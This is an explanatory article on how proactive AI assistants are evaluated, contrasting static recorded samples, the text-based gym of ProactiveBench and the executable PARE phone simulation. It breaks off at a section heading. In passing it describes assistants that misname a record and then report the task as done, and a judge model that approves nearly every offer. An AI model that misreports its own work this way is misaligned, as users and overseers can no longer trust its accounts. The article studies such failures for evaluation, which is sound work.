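# Testing proactive AI assistants: text simulations of user activity compared with executable environments

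## What is a proactive assistant, and what must a test of one observe?

A proactive assistant is an AI system that observes what a person does on a phone or computer and offers or does useful work without being asked. Most assistants built on language models are reactive, meaning they act when the user tells them to. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a shopping list. A user has half finished the list when a roommate texts that they are out of soap. A proactive assistant that has observed both the list and the message adds soap, while a reactive assistant with the same access does nothing until the user asks.

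The two assistants may be equally capable, but they differ in who has to notice that there is something to do. Users sometimes don't know that a task needs doing, and even when they do, explaining it to a machine takes effort. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an office example of this contrast. When John sends an email suggesting a meeting, the proactive assistant offers to schedule it, while a reactive one would wait for the instruction "schedule a meeting with John".

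Such assistants are now consumer products. OpenAI launched its Dots in September 2026. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user lets them access, and on 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100 monthly plan to its $20 one, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Meta released a rival agent, Muse, the same September. By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Fewer people used it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, a few weeks after the launch.

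Products differ in how much initiative they take. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), a Muse user shares a goal, and Muse then draws up a plan and moves the work forward on its own. An example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is closer to the soap case. The assistant notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs 300 dollars less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

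The idea of a proactive assistant predates language models. Nathani and colleagues trace it to the 1990s, when Pattie Maes proposed interface agents that would work as "personal apprentices", learning a user's preferences by watching and then helping with email and scheduling. In 1999, Eric Horvitz argued that whether such a program steps in should depend on its confidence and on how much harm a mistake would do.

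Horvitz's advice implies that stepping in is often wrong, and this makes a proactive assistant awkward to test. No request marks the start of a job, so the assistant also has to recognise when there is no job. Lu and colleagues build this into their definition. At each moment $t$ the assistant makes a prediction

$$P_t = f(E_t, A_t, S_t)$$

from recent events $E_t$ (an email arrives, an application closes), the user's activities $A_t$ (typing, clicking, chatting) and the state of the surroundings $S_t$ (files, open web pages). The prediction may be a task, or it may be empty. The verdict on it is 1 if the assistant offers a task and the user accepts, and also 1 if the assistant offers nothing and the user needs nothing. Silence towards a user who did need help scores 0, the same as an offer that the user turns down. An ordinary exam for a reactive assistant has no such case, since every item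 on it is a request.

### The steps of one episode

Nathani and colleagues built a simulated phone called PARE, after the title of their paper, and describe one complete episode of help in it. The user has been saving listings in an apartment app, and the episode continues as follows.

1. The assistant observes an event. An email arrives about the budget for the apartment search. The user gets a shortened notification, and the assistant gets the full text.
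2. It infers a goal. It takes the email as a new limit on the search, looks up the saved apartments and finds several that cost too much per month.
3. It chooses a moment. It can speak now or keep watching.
4. It makes a proposal, that is, an offer of help that the user may accept or reject. The proposal names the apartments over the limit and states what will happen if the user agrees to remove them.
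5. It gets an answer. Until the answer comes the assistant may look things up but may not change anything. Here the user approves.
6. It acts, and removes those apartments from the saved list.
7. The user and the assistant can see what follows. The saved list now holds only apartments within the budget, and the assistant goes back to observing.

A researcher could test the first two steps with a written record, because they don't require anyone to react or anything to change. She would give the assistant the email and the saved apartments, then check whether it concludes that the expensive ones should be removed. But in the episode, the email did not contain the saved apartments, and the assistant had to look them up. A written record therefore works only if its author anticipated what the assistant would look up.

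The timing of an offer is harder to capture in a written record, because the offer's value depends on what the user knows when it comes. Nathani and colleagues describe a typical failure. A notification shows the user the beginning of a new email, and the assistant, which has the whole email, immediately proposes to schedule a meeting. The user can't judge the proposal yet, so she ignores it and opens the email app to read the message herself. The same proposal would have had a better chance if the assistant had waited until she had read the email. An annotator looking at a record can mark the offer as too early, but the record will not include the user's response, which is part of what makes bad timing a problem.

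Either a real person or a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, must answer the assistant's proposals. A simulator works from a short brief. In one example from the PARE paper, it is told that an email about a meeting with Alice has arrived and that it should add the meeting to the calendar. The simulator then works on this task on the simulated phone, accepting or rejecting the proposals it receives along the way.

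The user's answer also changes what happens next, so a test cannot rely on a stock of prepared answers. If the user rejects the offer about the apartments, the assistant returns to observing and the user carries on, perhaps removing one of the listings by hand. The assistant then faces a situation that its own offer helped to produce, and an assistant that made a more tactful or later offer would have faced a different one.

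### What has to change, and where

For an assistant to act and for the results to be seen, a test must have both a responsive user and an environment that changes. The environment is everything in the test that the user and the assistant can observe or change, such as apps, messages and the clock. Its state is the set of facts that are true of it at a given moment.

Nathani and colleagues divide the state of their simulated phone into four parts: the screen open in the current app, the app in the foreground, the data stored across all the apps, and a limited history of recent actions and notifications for each of the two parties. The stored data matter most for judging help. This persistent state includes contacts, emails, calendar events and the contents of a shopping cart, and it stays the same until an action or event changes it. For example, when a user leaves the apartment app to read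 an email, the screen and the foreground app change but the saved apartments remain.

A state transition is a change from one state to another caused by an action or event. When the user taps a name in the contacts list, the state changes from the list screen to that contact's screen. When the assistant removes an apartment, the stored data changes. An incoming email also causes a transition, although neither the user nor the assistant acted.

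Language models produce text, so to act they use tool calls, which are structured commands that name an action and its details for a program to carry out. One such command might be "Remove the apartment with this identifier from the saved list." Even if the assistant correctly states what it intends to do, the tool call can still go wrong. The identifier may belong to another apartment, or the program may return an error that the assistant overlooks.

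So the user's approval at step 5 does not show that she got what she approved. The assistant might remove a cheap apartment by mistake, or miss an expensive one, and then tell her that the job is done. A test that stopped at her approval would record a success, so the test has to check the saved list. The mistake can also affect how she responds later. If she opens the list and finds a favourite missing, she has reason to be more suspicious of the next proposal.

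The definition of success in the PARE paper reflects this. For a goal $g$ that the user holds, the indicator

$$\mathrm{SUCCEED}(g,\; A_U \cup A_A,\; S_{final})$$

equals 1 when the actions of the user ($A_U$) and the assistant ($A_A$), taken together, have fulfilled the goal by the end of the episode, and $S_{final}$ is the state at that point. Of the three inputs, a researcher can write down only the goal beforehand. The actions depend on how the user and the assistant respond to each other, and the final state depends on what those actions did. It makes no difference to the indicator which of the two parties did the work. If the user adds the soap herself while the assistant is still deliberating, her goal is fulfilled, and an assistant that then adds soap again has made the list slightly worse.

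### Three kinds of test

Researchers have tested proactive assistants in three ways, which differ in how much of the episode takes place.

A static sample is a fixed record of a situation. The assistant is scored on it once, and nothing happens afterwards. In the soap case, the record would contain the half-finished list and the roommate's message, and the score would depend on whether the assistant offers to add soap. Nathani and colleagues classify the evaluations of two earlier systems, ContextAgent and ProAgent, as static.

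In a text-based gym, a language model writes descriptions of what happens, including after the user accepts an offer. It might write that the assistant added soap to the list and that the user then looked for shampoo. The main example is the gym that Lu and colleagues built for their ProactiveAgent project.

An executable environment has program code that carries out actions and updates persistent state. For example, when the assistant issues a tool call to add "soap" to a list, the code writes it into the stored list, and anyone who opens the list afterwards sees it there. Running actions as code on stored data, and drawing all later observations from that data, is called grounded execution. PARE is an executable environment that includes a simulated user.

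Nathani and colleagues hold that proactive agents "may only be faithfully evaluated through interaction". They reason that the assistant's behaviour shapes the user's, so nobody can assess whether the two together reached the user's goal without a real or simulated user who responds to the assistant. For reaching goals, this follows more or less directly from the definition of success above, but it does not show that every evaluation needs interaction. A good static sample can show, without interaction, whether an assistant can work out from an email what its user wants.

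The argument from interaction also does not rule out text-based gyms. The gym of Lu and colleagues has a kind of interaction, since a simulated user accepts or declines offers, and when the user accepts one, the gym generates further events in which the assistant carries out the task. To rule out such a gym, Nathani and colleagues need their further premise that the assistant's actions must modify a state it shares with the user. A written description of the outcome does not modify such a state.

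Someone could accept the point about interaction and still doubt this further premise, because a language model that kept perfect track of the shopping list in prose would serve a test about as well as a database would. Most of the case against text-based gyms depends on how close actual models come to that, which is an empirical question.

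## How do text-based gyms and static samples test an assistant?

Lu and colleagues used their text-based gym to generate training data and compared assistants on a separate set of 233 recorded events. The assistant makes one prediction about each event, a judge model accepts or rejects it, and nothing happens afterwards. ProactiveBench, their name for the whole collection, contains both the gym's output and these static samples, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

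### How the gym writes events

Lu and colleagues began by recording real user activity with a monitoring program built on ActivityWatch, an open-source activity logger. The program recorded keyboard and mouse input, clipboard contents, web pages and programming tools. The raw logs are hard to read. One ten-second entry, for example, consists of a mouse click, a half-legible search for something about "swift ui" and a press of the Enter key. The researchers merged such entries into longer segments, and a language model turned these into plain sentences about what the user did.

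These sentences then served as patterns for invented events. Annotators supplied some seed jobs, and OpenAI's GPT-4o produced more in coding, writing and daily life. For each job, the model wrote a scenario that listed the software and tools involved, filled in details such as the date, and added example events in the style of the real ones.

Within a scenario, a user agent (also GPT-4o) plays the person and describes its next step toward finishing the job. The gym expands the description into detailed events, one at a time. Its instructions call for occasional failures and surprises, and for an error when the user tries something impossible. The assistant reads each event as it comes and either proposes a task or stays silent.

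If the user agent rejects a proposal, the gym generates more events. If it accepts, the assistant starts using the scenario's tools, such as file commands or a switch for a smart lamp. After each tool use, the gym generates an event describing the result, and GPT-4o updates its notes on the things involved. The assistant then reads the new event and takes its next step, continuing until it finishes or the user interrupts.

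The gym produced 6,790 training events from 136 scenarios, spread fairly evenly over coding, writing and daily life. Some of these events could occur only because the user agent had accepted an earlier offer, so they could not appear in a log of an unassisted user.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

All of this depends on sensible verdicts from the simulated user. Under the scoring rule of Lu and colleagues, an accepted offer and a justified silence both earn 1. In symbols, the verdict at time $t$ is

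$$R_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{when the assistant makes an offer} \\ 1 - N_t & \text{when it stays silent} \end{cases}$$

where $a_t$ is 1 for an accepted offer and 0 for a rejected one, and $N_t$ is 1 if the user needs help and 0 if not. The aim is to make the average of $R_t$ as high as possible. To score a silence, someone has to decide whether the user needed anything, although there is no offer to react to.

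Human annotators supplied both kinds of verdict. Nine language models proposed tasks for each event, and Lu and colleagues kept five of the proposals. Three annotators marked each proposal "accept", "reject" or "reject all", and the majority decided. "Reject all" meant that nothing in the events called for help, so it set $N_t$ to 0. Lu and colleagues used 1,640 of the resulting 1,760 labelled entries to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, as the judge, and set aside 120 to check it.

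On those 120 entries the judge reached an F1 score of 91.80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the judge's acceptances that the annotators also accepted, and recall, the share of the annotators' acceptances that the judge also accepted. The published percentages are consistent with thirty entries for each of four cases: a wanted offer, an unwanted offer, a correct silence and a missed need. The judge agreed with the annotators on all sixty offers, and all ten of its mistakes were on silences. GPT-4o without special training accepted 119 of the 120 entries, including every unwanted offer, so as a simulated user it would have approved almost anything an assistant did.

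One of the paper's examples shows why it is hard to judge whether an assistant was right to stay silent. A user searches for remote-working software and spends nearly three minutes going through the results. The assistant offers nothing, and the judge marks this as correct on the ground that the user is absorbed and would not welcome an interruption. Another user might have wanted a short comparison of the leading programs. Nobody asked the user whether they wanted help, and the annotators who labelled the judge's training data were also reading about someone else's activity.

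### Scores on the 233 test events

Lu and colleagues are inconsistent about where the test events came from. In their introduction, they seem to say that the gym generated the events to reflect real logs, but when describing the experiments, they say they collected all 233 in the real world. Both could be roughly true if a language model only reworded the logs.

The results contain another discrepancy. In one paragraph, the best assistant has an F1 of 66.07%, and fine-tuning raises Llama 3.1 8B from 44.78% to 61.74%. In the results table, the best assistant has 66.47%, and Llama rises from 55.06% to 66.25%. The figures below come from the table, which matches the paper's introduction.

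| Assistant | F1 | Share of offers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned on the gym's events | 66.47% | 50.22% | 50.66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the gym's events | 66.25% | 50.24% | 52.86% |
| GPT-4o | 64.60% | 51.85% | 49.78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.00% | 54.63% | 49.78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.15% | 64.73% | 36.12% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 31.65% | 62.69% | 52.42% |

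Lu and colleagues call the middle column the false-alarm rate. It is the share of an assistant's offers that the judge rejected, not the share of quiet moments that the assistant interrupted. The judge rejected half the offers from even the best assistant. GPT-4o-mini, for example, would offer help when the user had only switched from one program to another.

F1 ignores correct silence because it combines only the share of needs that the assistant met and the share of its offers that the judge accepted. The main text describes recall as if it included correct silences, but the table fits only the appendix's formula, which excludes them. Accuracy does count correct silence, and is the average of $R_t$ that the assistant should maximise. Claude 3 Sonnet is last by a wide margin on F1 but second on accuracy. The published percentages imply that it stayed silent on about 70% of the events and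 was right to do so more than half the time. The fine-tuned Qwen2 stayed silent on about four events in the whole set.

So the assistant with the headline score of 66.47% rarely stayed silent. These models are from 2024 and their scores are out of date, but the problem with F1 applies to any newer assistant tested on the same events.

Lu and colleagues also tried two variations. In one, an assistant could offer up to three tasks at once and succeeded if the judge accepted any of them, which raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 52.15% to 78.80%. In the other, the assistant showed the judge a draft and could revise it. Assistants tended to respond to criticism by proposing nothing. GPT-4o's recall dropped from 98.11% to 56.76% and its F1 also fell, even though the same judge criticised the drafts and scored the final versions.

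The test on these events ends once an offer is accepted. In one of the paper's cases, a user is connecting a payment service to a program, and the fine-tuned Llama model offers to help while GPT-4o stays silent. The Llama model would get the same credit even if it couldn't find the user a decent tutorial.

### Recordings from glasses and screens

Computer logs contain little about what people do away from the keyboard. *ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested help for someone wearing smart glasses and earphones, but most of its 1,000 samples are text. Annotators wrote 200 descriptions of everyday moments, covering what the wearer saw and heard, any phone notifications and, where relevant, the wearer's habits and tastes. Language models then produced more samples on the same pattern, which the annotators checked. A smaller set of 300 samples adds video, either stock footage or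 scenes the researchers recorded.

Each sample has a score from 1 to 5 for how much the situation calls for help. At 1 or 2, the assistant should stay silent. At 3 or above, the sample also lists the tool calls the assistant should make, chosen from twenty tools. With ten worked examples in its instructions, GPT-4o judged correctly whether to help in 92.1% of the samples, but scored only 59.6% for getting the tool calls right in every detail. When the researchers removed the descriptions of the person's habits and tastes, the accuracy of their own assistant on the samples with video fell from 83% to 72%.

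Some of the twenty tools would take real actions, such as sending an email, booking a ride or adding an event to the user's agenda. But the score compares the assistant's tool call with the annotators' call. Nobody checks the agenda afterwards, and an assistant loses marks for finding another good way to help.

For *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the same group recorded people's real days. Twenty volunteers in five cities wore camera glasses or a chest camera and carried a phone, producing 92 hours of video, sound, movement and location data. The volunteers then watched their recordings, marked the periods in which they would have accepted help, and described the help they expected. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average, and an offer counts as well timed if it falls inside one. The scoring also covers the choice of tools, and a language model rates how useful each response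 would have been.

This avoids the difficulty that Lu's annotators faced, because the people judging the offers were present for the activity. They can also mark preferences that an outsider would not guess. One volunteer wanted price comparisons for expensive goods such as electronics but not for cheap everyday ones, so offers to compare prices on the cheap goods counted as false alarms.

Yang and colleagues tested ProAgent on recordings and in a user study with twenty people, 85% of whom were satisfied with the assistant and willing to use it in daily life. Nathani and colleagues object that ProAgent lacks interaction with a dynamic environment, which is fair as a description of the scores on recordings but not of the whole study. The participants' satisfaction is useful evidence about whether the assistant's offers were a nuisance, but weaker evidence about whether the offers achieved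 what the user wanted.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, captured at one screenshot a second and divided into 28,528 events. It treats users as needing help when they turn to a chatbot or a similar tool, so it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of when help would be welcome. From the preceding five minutes of activity, the assistant must predict whether the user needs help now and, if so, what the user is about to ask.

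This task was hard for models. The best model without further training, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right about the timing 64.4% of the time, and the published figures imply that guessing would have achieved about 50%. Models that used only the recent activity identified the type of request in at most 38.2% of cases.

The labels record what people actually did, but they assume that a user who needs help will ask for it. This suits proactive assistants badly, because a user who hasn't noticed that there is something to do will not ask a chatbot about it. The benchmark therefore counts needs like the one in the soap and shopping list example as no need, and it measures how well a model predicts requests. Tang and colleagues deliberately picked "no need" moments that resembled the moments of need, to stop models from scoring well on obvious cases such as an idle screen. This makes the test more demanding,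 but it probably also increases the number of moments when the assistant loses marks for an offer the user would have welcomed.

### Why real behaviour matters for timing

Recorded data have a clear advantage in the rhythm of human behaviour. Tang and colleagues measured it with a burstiness score,

$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap between one interaction with a chatbot and the next, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular interactions give −1, gaps that follow the pattern of random arrivals give about 0, and tight clusters with long pauses between them push the score towards 1. The people in the recordings scored 0.787. The researchers then gave a language model the same possible moments and let it decide at each one whether to interact. It scored 0.166. A simulated user of this kind spreads its requests out, while a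 real one asks several things in quick succession and then nothing for hours. An assistant that has learned its timing from the simulation could well interrupt at the wrong moments.

Their training experiment gave a similar result. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 741 real examples raised its accuracy at judging timing from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62.1%. Part of this gap may exist because the real examples, unlike the synthetic ones, came from the same collection as the test. The synthetic examples also came from a different generator than the one in Lu and colleagues' gym, so the result does not measure the quality of that gym's events.

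*Beyond Reactivity* (2025), which introduces a benchmark built on generated documents, attributes the scarcity of real data to privacy and the labour of annotation. Privacy also limits what recordings of real activity contain. ProAgentBench filtered out sensitive applications, such as banking and medical ones, and let participants delete any screenshot without giving a reason. The recordings therefore omit some of the situations in which a clumsy offer or mistaken action by the assistant would do the most harm.

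### A simulated home and a timetable

A single sample cannot show whether an assistant talks too much over a whole day. An offer that is welcome once an hour may be annoying every three minutes. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates entire days at home. A language model plays one of 32 invented people, who cook, work, rest and do other activities for ten to thirty minutes at a time. Every two and a half minutes, the assistant makes a recommendation or stays silent. Another model, acting on the simulated person's behalf, gives the assistant one point each for content, frequency, timing and manner.

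The simulation stores what the person was doing and what the assistant recommended, so the tenth suggestion in an hour can score a point lower than the first. The assistant trains on the ratings at the end of each simulated day. Over two weeks, its average score rose from about 2.2 to about 3.3 out of 4, and its recommendations fell from 24 an hour to around 6. Ten graduate students gave the simulated days an average of 8.25 out of 10 for naturalness, and three graduate students considered 90.54% of the ratings reasonable.

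The assistant in ProPerSim makes recommendations as text and cannot carry out actions for the user. For example, it can recommend a book to someone drinking an espresso, but it has no tool to order the book, and the person doesn't have to respond by reading. The recommendation directly affects the score. It can affect the rest of the person's day only through their internal state of memories, plans and emotions, which determines their activities together with the house and their personality.

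*PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tests an assistant on structured data that change, with a user who never answers. The assistant reads chat messages and maintains the user's timetable with commands to insert, update or delete events. Li and colleagues first decided how each appointment would develop and then had a language model write chats to match, so they know what the timetable should contain at every step. They prefer checking the timetable to comparing the assistant's wording with a reference answer or asking a language model for a verdict, because neither of those methods reliably shows that a response was correct.

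Scoring the timetable means that different commands can count as correct if they produce the same result. For example, an assistant can move a meeting with one update, or delete it and insert a new one. This scoring also reveals mistakes that a plausible sentence might hide. When Jerry, the user, says he will no longer attend an event, the assistant should delete it from his timetable, but models often kept the event and took his name off the list of participants. GPT-5.1 got 26.7% of the timetables entirely right, while people managed 90.5%. Models again struggled to recognize when to do nothing. DeepSeek-V3.2 issued commands at 96.5% of the steps where nothing needed to change.

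The commands in ProEvent therefore partly resemble executed actions, since they alter a structured timetable and the score depends on the accumulated result. But the chats were complete before the test began, so no colleague can respond if the assistant deletes the wrong meeting. Li and colleagues also stop tracking an event once the assistant has made a mistake about it, so they cannot see whether the assistant would notice and correct the mistake.

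### After a different offer

A recording of an unassisted user shows only what happened when nobody made an offer. Suppose an assistant in a test like ProAgent's tells a woman approaching a bus stop that the next bus is fifteen minutes away. She might have gone for a coffee or walked if she had known this, but in the recording she stands and waits. The test can still score the offer, using the period that she marked afterwards, but it cannot show how she would have responded. If the assistant then offers her something to read while she waits, it is responding to a situation that its first offer might have prevented.

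Human verdicts slightly extend what a record can test, because an annotator can say which of several offers for the same event a user would accept. The judge of Lu and colleagues does this automatically for any offer. Either way, the verdict predicts only whether the user would accept an offer, not whether they would then be pleased with the work, cancel it halfway, or become less willing to accept the next offer.

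When the assistant stays silent, rightly or wrongly, a recording of an unassisted user still shows accurately what happened next. A researcher can read on and see whether the user managed alone, struggled for ten minutes or opened a chatbot. Recordings are therefore strong evidence about when an assistant should have spoken up and what people need when nobody helps them. But if the assistant makes an offer, the recording doesn't show how the user would respond, so someone or something has to supply the continuation. The gym of Lu and colleagues can generate one continuation for an accepted offer and another for a rejected one, but each is useful only while it stays consistent with everything that came before.

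## What does it mean to say that a text simulation cannot track state?

Nathani and colleagues argue that Lu and colleagues' gym cannot stay consistent in this way. They point out that neither the simulated user nor the assistant executes any tool calls in it, and that its events are only sentences describing outcomes. They conclude that "the gym cannot track state".

Lu and colleagues list "state maintenance" as one of the gym's two functions, alongside generating events. To set up a scenario, the gym creates entities, such as a browser or a development kit, and gives each one properties, such as a name or a version number. After every new event, it gathers the earlier changes to the entities involved, and GPT-4o writes their new states. The simulated clock also advances by an amount that suits the event. The next event is meant to follow from the latest state.

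The two papers disagree more about state than about tool calls. The assistant in the gym issues commands, for example to the smart lamp, but a language model invented the lamp along with the rest of the scenario, and no program implements it. Nathani and colleagues are right that nothing executes the command. It is less clear that the gym therefore fails to track the lamp's state.

### The missing prompt

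The gym's prompts are printed in the appendix to the conference version of the paper by Lu and colleagues. The one headed "Prompt for Status Updating" repeats the judge's prompt, apart from a spelling difference and a missing article. Its instructions are to evaluate the assistant's proposed task as the user would and to answer "accepted" or "rejected". It lacks the instructions for rewriting the entities that one would expect from its heading, and it mentions neither entities nor the clock.

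This is probably a mistake in assembling the appendix, but it leaves the paper unclear about the form in which the gym stores its states, whether GPT-4o rewrites all of an entity's properties or only those that changed, and whether anything checks the result.

In the prompt for writing events, Lu and colleagues tell the model to keep new events consistent with "historical events", but they don't mention the current state of the entities. The state may reach the model in another part of its input. If it doesn't, the model bases new events on earlier ones, and the notes on each entity don't affect what happens next.

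The project's code is public, but a user, JaejinCho (2025), reported in *Question regarding training schemes* that the gym did not work as configured when they tried to generate data with it. When JaejinCho also asked where the idea for the gym came from, luyaxi, a collaborator on the project, said it was based on Gymnasium, a standard interface for training agents, and TextWorld, Microsoft's system for generating text games.

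A simulation can communicate entirely in text and still track its state exactly. In Microsoft's TextWorld, the player reads prose, but a program stores the facts that currently hold in the game and can report them, along with the commands the player may use and whether the player has won or lost. Calling an environment a "gym" doesn't specify how its state is tracked either. In Gymnasium, an agent submits an action through a function called `step()`, which updates the environment and returns the next observation. Farama's *Env*, the documentation for this interface, allows the environment to have "arbitrary behind-the-scenes dynamics", so either ordinary code or a language model could do the updating.

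### Four ways to keep the facts

Whether a text simulation can track state depends on where the facts are kept and what updates them. There are four possible arrangements, and the criticism by Nathani and colleagues differs in strength against each.

A text simulation may store no state, in which case the criticism is literally true. A language model writes each event from a general description of the scenario, perhaps with the latest event added. If the assistant renamed a file ten events ago, the new name is lost unless later events happen to repeat it.

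In other simulations, the state is only implied by the event history. The simulation gives the model a full list of events but keeps no separate record of the current state, so anyone who wants to know it must work it out from the list. This can be difficult, as two examples from the published data of Lu and colleagues show. In one, a user types "badrandResearch.m" and thirteen seconds later is working on a file called "brandResearch.md". The user probably corrected a typing error, but the events could also describe two separate files, and the simulation has no folder to check. In the other, a mouse click is listed after a spell of typing, although its timestamp is more than five minutes earlier. Uncertainty about order could matter if a user had changed the same appointment twice, because the current details would depend on which change came last.

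The criticism is also literally true of implied state, since no part of the simulation stores the current facts. It is less damaging here because a careful reader can often work them out. Problems can still arise because several models have to do this separately. One writes the next event, another plays the user, and a third may act as the judge.

A simulation can also have a written state that a model updates. This is the arrangement that Lu and colleagues describe. It can be put as

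$$S_{t+1} = M(H_t, E_{t+1})$$

where $E_{t+1}$ is the new event, $H_t$ is the record of earlier changes to the entities involved, and $M$ is the language model. The state exists, it carries over from one event to the next, and later events are meant to depend on it. Taken literally, then, the criticism is false of this arrangement. The fact that events are not executable does not imply that nobody can keep track of them. A receptionist with a paper diary tracks appointments without running any code.

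The criticism still holds as a claim about reliability, if it means that the model will too often get the update wrong. The model can change a fact that should have stayed the same, or leave one that should have changed. It can easily make the second mistake by overlooking an entity. For example, moving an appointment changes the calendar but may also affect a reminder and a taxi booking, and someone or something has to recognise that.

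Each update to the notes would need to be very reliable for the notes to stay correct through a whole scenario. The gym's training data average about 50 events per scenario. Suppose that each update has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake, that mistakes are independent, and that nothing ever corrects them. After 50 events, the notes would be fully correct in only about 60% of scenarios. Raising that to 95% would require cutting the chance of a mistake to about 0.1% per update. This rough calculation is pessimistic because many mistakes would concern facts that don't matter to the test. A current model would also presumably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o.

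Finally, a simulation can have stored data that code updates. Nathani and colleagues write the transition function of PARE as

$$T: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A}_U \times \mathcal{A}_A \to \mathcal{S}$$

In an executable environment, code takes the current state, the user's action and the assistant's action, and computes the next state. In the basic version the code is deterministic, so the same actions in the same state always lead to the same next state. Facts that an action doesn't concern stay as they were because the code doesn't change them. The criticism that text simulations cannot track state therefore does not apply to executable environments. The code may still contain errors, but they recur under the same conditions, so a researcher can find and fix them.

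Nathani and colleagues also say, more carefully, that tools in earlier work "do not modify persistent state". This fits the written notes better. GPT-4o does modify the notes, but it rewrites them after every event, so there is no guarantee that the parts the event should have left unchanged will persist.

### What tracking state requires

A test environment for a proactive assistant must preserve state changes, show all observers the same facts, block impossible actions, and let someone check the final state.

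Persistence includes tracking which changes took effect. In PARE's calendar app, a user edits a draft of an event, and the stored event changes only when she saves the draft. If she types a new time and then discards the draft, the event keeps its old time. A model that records state in prose would have to track that she entered the new time but never saved it.

In PARE, the user and the assistant act on the same database in different ways. The user sees less than the assistant does and cannot watch the assistant's actions, but if both look up the same appointment, they find the same time.

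Lu and colleagues define both the assistant's prediction and the user's verdict as depending on the state $S_t$. But their printed examples of the input to the assistant and the judge contain only times and event sentences, with no description of the entities. These examples appear to come from recorded activity, so an episode in the gym may supply more. If it doesn't, even perfect notes on the entities would help the assistant and the judge only through the facts that the event sentences included.

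The gym raises an error for an impossible action only if GPT-4o detects the problem. In PARE, the program determines which commands are available at each moment. A user looking at the calendar's agenda cannot edit an event without opening it first, because the agenda screen has no command for editing.

A discrepancy in the paper by Nathani and colleagues illustrates the difference. They tell the simulated user in its prompt that the accept and reject commands are always available, but according to their main text, the program offers these commands only while a proposal is waiting for an answer. If the program works as described, the mistaken instruction does little harm, because any attempt to accept a proposal that doesn't exist will fail.

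The last requirement, a final state that someone can check, is the hardest for written notes to meet. PARE counts a goal as reached only if a check written for the scenario finds it fulfilled in the stored data. A researcher could often learn something from GPT-4o's notes at the end of an episode, but if the model wrongly described an action as successful and then updated its notes to match, the notes would contain the same error.

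### A dentist appointment at 15:00

Suppose Maria has a dentist appointment in her calendar for Thursday at 15:00. The practice sends a message asking her to come at 16:00 instead. The assistant proposes to move the calendar entry, and Maria accepts. Later her colleague Tom, who knows only about the original time, writes: "I know you're at the dentist at 15:00 on Thursday. Could we have a call at 16:00?"

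In an executable environment, the calendar holds a record titled "Dentist" with a start time of 15:00. The assistant's tool call specifies this record and the new time, and the program changes the start time to 16:00. Tom's message mentions 15:00, but it is stored in the messaging app and the calendar record stays at 16:00. Anyone who opens the calendar can see that Tom has the old time.

A text-based gym uses the same kind of sentence to record what is true and what a character believes. After Maria accepts, the gym writes that the appointment is now at 16:00. Tom's message is then added as another event, and GPT-4o updates its notes again. It may correctly treat the message as Tom's mistake, or it may take "dentist at 15:00" as the latest news about the appointment and change the time back. If the gym has only the event history, each model that reads it has to interpret Tom's message again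 every time the appointment matters.

The table shows what could happen to three assistants if the gym gets this wrong or describes what each assistant was supposed to do rather than what it did.

| What the assistant does | Calendar data at the end | Verdict from the data | Possible verdict from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the appointment, then warns Maria that Tom's call would clash with it | Dentist at 16:00, no call | Pass | Fail, because the notes again have the dentist at 15:00 and the warning looks mistaken |
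| Moves the appointment, then gets Maria's approval to book Tom's call at 16:00 | Dentist and call both at 16:00 | Fail | Pass, because the notes show no clash |
| Names the wrong record in its tool call and tells Maria that the job is done | Dentist at 15:00, another event moved | Fail | Pass, because the gym writes that the dentist appointment has moved |

The first two rows are the most worrying, because a single slip ranks the careless assistant, which relied on Tom's message, above the one that looked up the new time. Running more scenarios would average out random noise in the scores, but it will not help if slips tend to penalise assistants for knowing the true state.

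The error in the third row can occur without any confusion about Tom. Maria approved a move to 16:00, so a sentence reporting that move naturally continues the story. To avoid the error, the gym would need a list of records with identifiers, and the model would have to compare the assistant's command with that list. With stored data, the program changes whichever record the command names, so the mistake is visible in the calendar.

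The model can avoid all of these wrong verdicts. If it keeps the appointment at 16:00 in its notes, recognises that Tom's message is out of date and reads the assistant's commands closely, the text version will pass and fail the same assistants as the code.

Mistakes of this kind in Lu and colleagues' gym would also have a limited effect on their published scores. An error about an appointment could train an assistant to behave wrongly, but it would not directly affect the verdicts on the test events. Lu and colleagues also state on the project's page that the test events come from recorded human activity.

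An executable environment can also produce incoherent events, even though it stores data. In PARE, the scenario's writer can schedule messages in advance, at a fixed time or relative to another event. Suppose one of these is a message from the dental practice thanking Maria for agreeing to 16:00. If she turns down the assistant's proposal and keeps her original time, the message may still arrive. The calendar will correctly show 15:00, but the assistant will have to interpret a message that a real dentist would not have sent.

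## How accurately do language models predict state changes?

Whether a text-based gym keeps Maria's dentist appointment at 16:00 depends on how often its language model gets an update wrong. Several research groups have measured this error rate, mostly because they want to train agents cheaply. They run an action in a working program, record what changes, and have a language model predict those changes. These studies did not examine the gym of Lu and colleagues, but the models they tested do much the same job as GPT-4o does there.

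### GPT-4 and the text games

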